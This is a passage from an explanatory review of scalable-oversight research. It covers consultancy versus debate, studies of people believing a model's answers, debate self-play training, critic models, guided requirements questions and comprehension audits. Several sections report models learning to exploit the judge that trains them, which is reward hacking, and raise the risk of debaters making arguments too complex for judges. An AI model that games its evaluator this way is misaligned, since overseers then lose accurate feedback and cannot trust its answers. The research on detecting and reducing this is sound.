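Outside experiments, a novice usually sees one model's answer and decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this has the structure of consultancy. But a real assistant normally defends its own best answer, which is often right. If a model is right 75% of the time, a novice can reach 75% accuracy by always believing it, compared with 50% for an adviser who is wrong half the time. Help in judging that model's answers is useful only if it raises the novice's accuracy above 75%.

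*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that made this comparison. The questions covered medicine or surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a chatbot that was right on exactly three of them. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% if they had believed the chatbot every time.

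Half of these people had also read an argument for each answer before chatting. They reached 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong, and those cases matter most for oversight.

In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, again right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half of them also got a list of research questions written by GPT-4. The freelancers with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

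Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the model's argument, including parts that didn't settle the question. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing an AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers lowered people's scores, but its results show that careful research could expose many of the errors.

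Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' trial, in which people chatting with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that people may have used a simple strategy, answering when they knew and otherwise believing the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 42 of 100 four-option questions. Guessing the other 58 would bring the total to about 57. Taking the model's answers instead, which are right 57% of the time, would bring it to about 75. These totals match the averages that Bowman and colleagues reported for participants without and with the model. The calculation shows that people could have got the same result without detecting any of the model's errors, though it doesn't prove that they used this strategy.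 The strategy's advantage over the model alone disappears as models come to know everything their judges know.

This matters for training because a judge who always believes the model gives it no useful feedback. Kenton and colleagues looked separately at cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The judges found wrong answers about as convincing as right ones. With an opponent present, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

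An invented example shows why overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 72 | 62 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Judge's accuracy, % | 74 | 74 |
| Chance of reward for a right answer, % | 90 | 77.5 |
| Chance of reward for a wrong answer, % | 90 | 40 |

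The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but training with the single adviser would reward right and wrong answers equally often, while training with debate would clearly favour right ones. This assumes that the model doesn't discover which wrong answers the judge tends to accept, and only a training run can test that.

### Training models to debate

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each. They scored each speech by the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, then trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring speech. The training did not use the correct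 answers. They also trained other copies of the model in the same way to act as single advisers.

On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the debaters at the start of this training. Training the advisers did not improve the judge's accuracy. The trained debaters quoted 96% more of the story, whereas the advisers appeared to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Debaters who won under the training judge also won under an untrained GPT-4o judge (correlation 0.98). For advisers the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge used to train them.

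Most of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing both sides. Averaged over stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% with one adviser, 72% when it read each side's adviser separately and the researchers averaged its verdicts, 75% when it read both advisers together, and 77% with debate. The judge was as accurate after one round of debate, when neither side could reply, as after two. Rebuttals therefore seem to have added little, although the original argument for debate relied on them. Stronger debaters might make more use of rebuttals. They might also learn to make arguments too complicated for the judge to follow, which Arnesen and colleagues did not rule out.

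The judge became more accurate, but the experiment doesn't show that the trained model understood the stories better. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, so it learned to argue for either side. To train a model on the task itself, developers would have to let it choose its own answer, use the debate verdicts to reward that choice, and then score its answers against the answer key.

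The 2026 experiment in which a smaller Gemini model judged competition maths comes closest to this. Without an opponent, the model being trained learned to exploit its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that adding an opponent reduced this exploitation. This is more direct evidence than a rise in judge accuracy, but the judge was a language model, and people may have weaknesses that such a judge lacks.

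### Pointing out flaws

A critic has a narrower role than a debater. It names a specific fault in a piece of work, and the judge checks it. If the critic writes that a summary gives the wrong year, a novice can look up the year without rereading the whole source. In the Codenames experiment, such criticisms made a negligent judge much harder to exploit but did not help a biased one.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. The researchers also compared how well a model could tell good work from bad with how well it could explain what was wrong. The results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that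 they did not put into their criticisms. A judge who reads only the criticisms will miss flaws that the model could detect but did not describe.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained models to critique code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticism to a human's 63% of the time, and the critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, but they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false reports. Both papers mainly measured how well people and models find flaws, and a model's behaviour depends only partly on the accuracy of the ratings it is trained on.

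In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual arrangement and had a weak model criticise a stronger model's answers. The critic doesn't need the correct answer to point out, as a novice might, that a condition is missing or a special case needs checking. The strong model then uses the criticism to revise its answer.

With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on an instruction-following test, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions. For a different pair of models, accuracy on 60 competition maths problems rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two correct answers.

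Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. The experiment did not test the strong model revising its work without criticism. Jin and colleagues did reuse criticisms that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. On the instruction test, even these criticisms raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 77.8% to 88.0%. On the science questions, these criticisms brought no improvement, while the best criticisms raised the chance from 83.8% to 92.4%, so the content of the criticism clearly mattered there.

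They then trained the strong model to do without the critic. One copy of the model saw the criticism, and they trained a second copy, which did not see it, to match the first copy's predictions for each successive word. On the instruction test, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

The researchers kept a criticism only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so these results don't show that a novice's criticism is enough to train a stronger model. Without an answer key or an automatic test, misleading criticisms would have stayed in the training data, and the researchers' comparison suggests these can cancel out the benefit.

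### Asking the novice easier questions

Sometimes the novice knows what they want but can't specify it. Someone who asks an AI to build a website, for example, may not know about many of the decisions involved. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the user about those decisions before the work begins.

The system divides the project into a tree of topics and asks the user to choose or rank a few options on each. For a tool that monitors a website's speed, one question is whether to send an alert only when many users are affected or also for small fluctuations. The user can answer "don't know" or "don't care". After each topic, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. At the end it writes a requirements document, which professional developers use to specify what a product must do.

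Zhou and colleagues scored the result by writing a detailed target document for each of 37 real websites and counting how many of its requirements the new document met. The table gives the percentages.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

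The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares guided questions with free conversation for Gemini, where free conversation did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, guided questions gave a relative gain of about 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

Zhou and colleagues call this a sandwiching test, but language models filled nearly all the roles. One model simulated the novice and another scored the documents in place of an expert. The simulated novice could see the target document, so it always had a specific target to describe, which real customers often lack. One real non-expert also used the system on ten projects, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions.

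Unlike most work on assisted judges, this study trained a model on the novice's feedback and then measured performance on the task. It used reinforcement learning to improve the model that asks the questions, penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". This feedback alone raised the average score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding rewards based on the target document, which plays the expert's part here, raised it to 55.9%. With the novice's feedback alone, scores fell on two of the three parts of the document that training had not covered, although they rose on all three when GPT-5 did the writing instead.

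Unlike debate, guided questions help novices express what they already know they want, but someone still has to check whether the finished website is secure.

### Use by developers

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. Some companies may use them without publishing it. When OpenAI released its code critics in 2024, it said it was beginning to build similar models into its rating process, but the announcement doesn't show how widely raters came to use them or whether the models trained on their ratings improved.

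The amount of work to check is growing quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more than humans can review well before its output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. An expert with no time to read the code is in much the same position as the evaluators who had ten minutes per program. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If those people can't, development of the work would stop.
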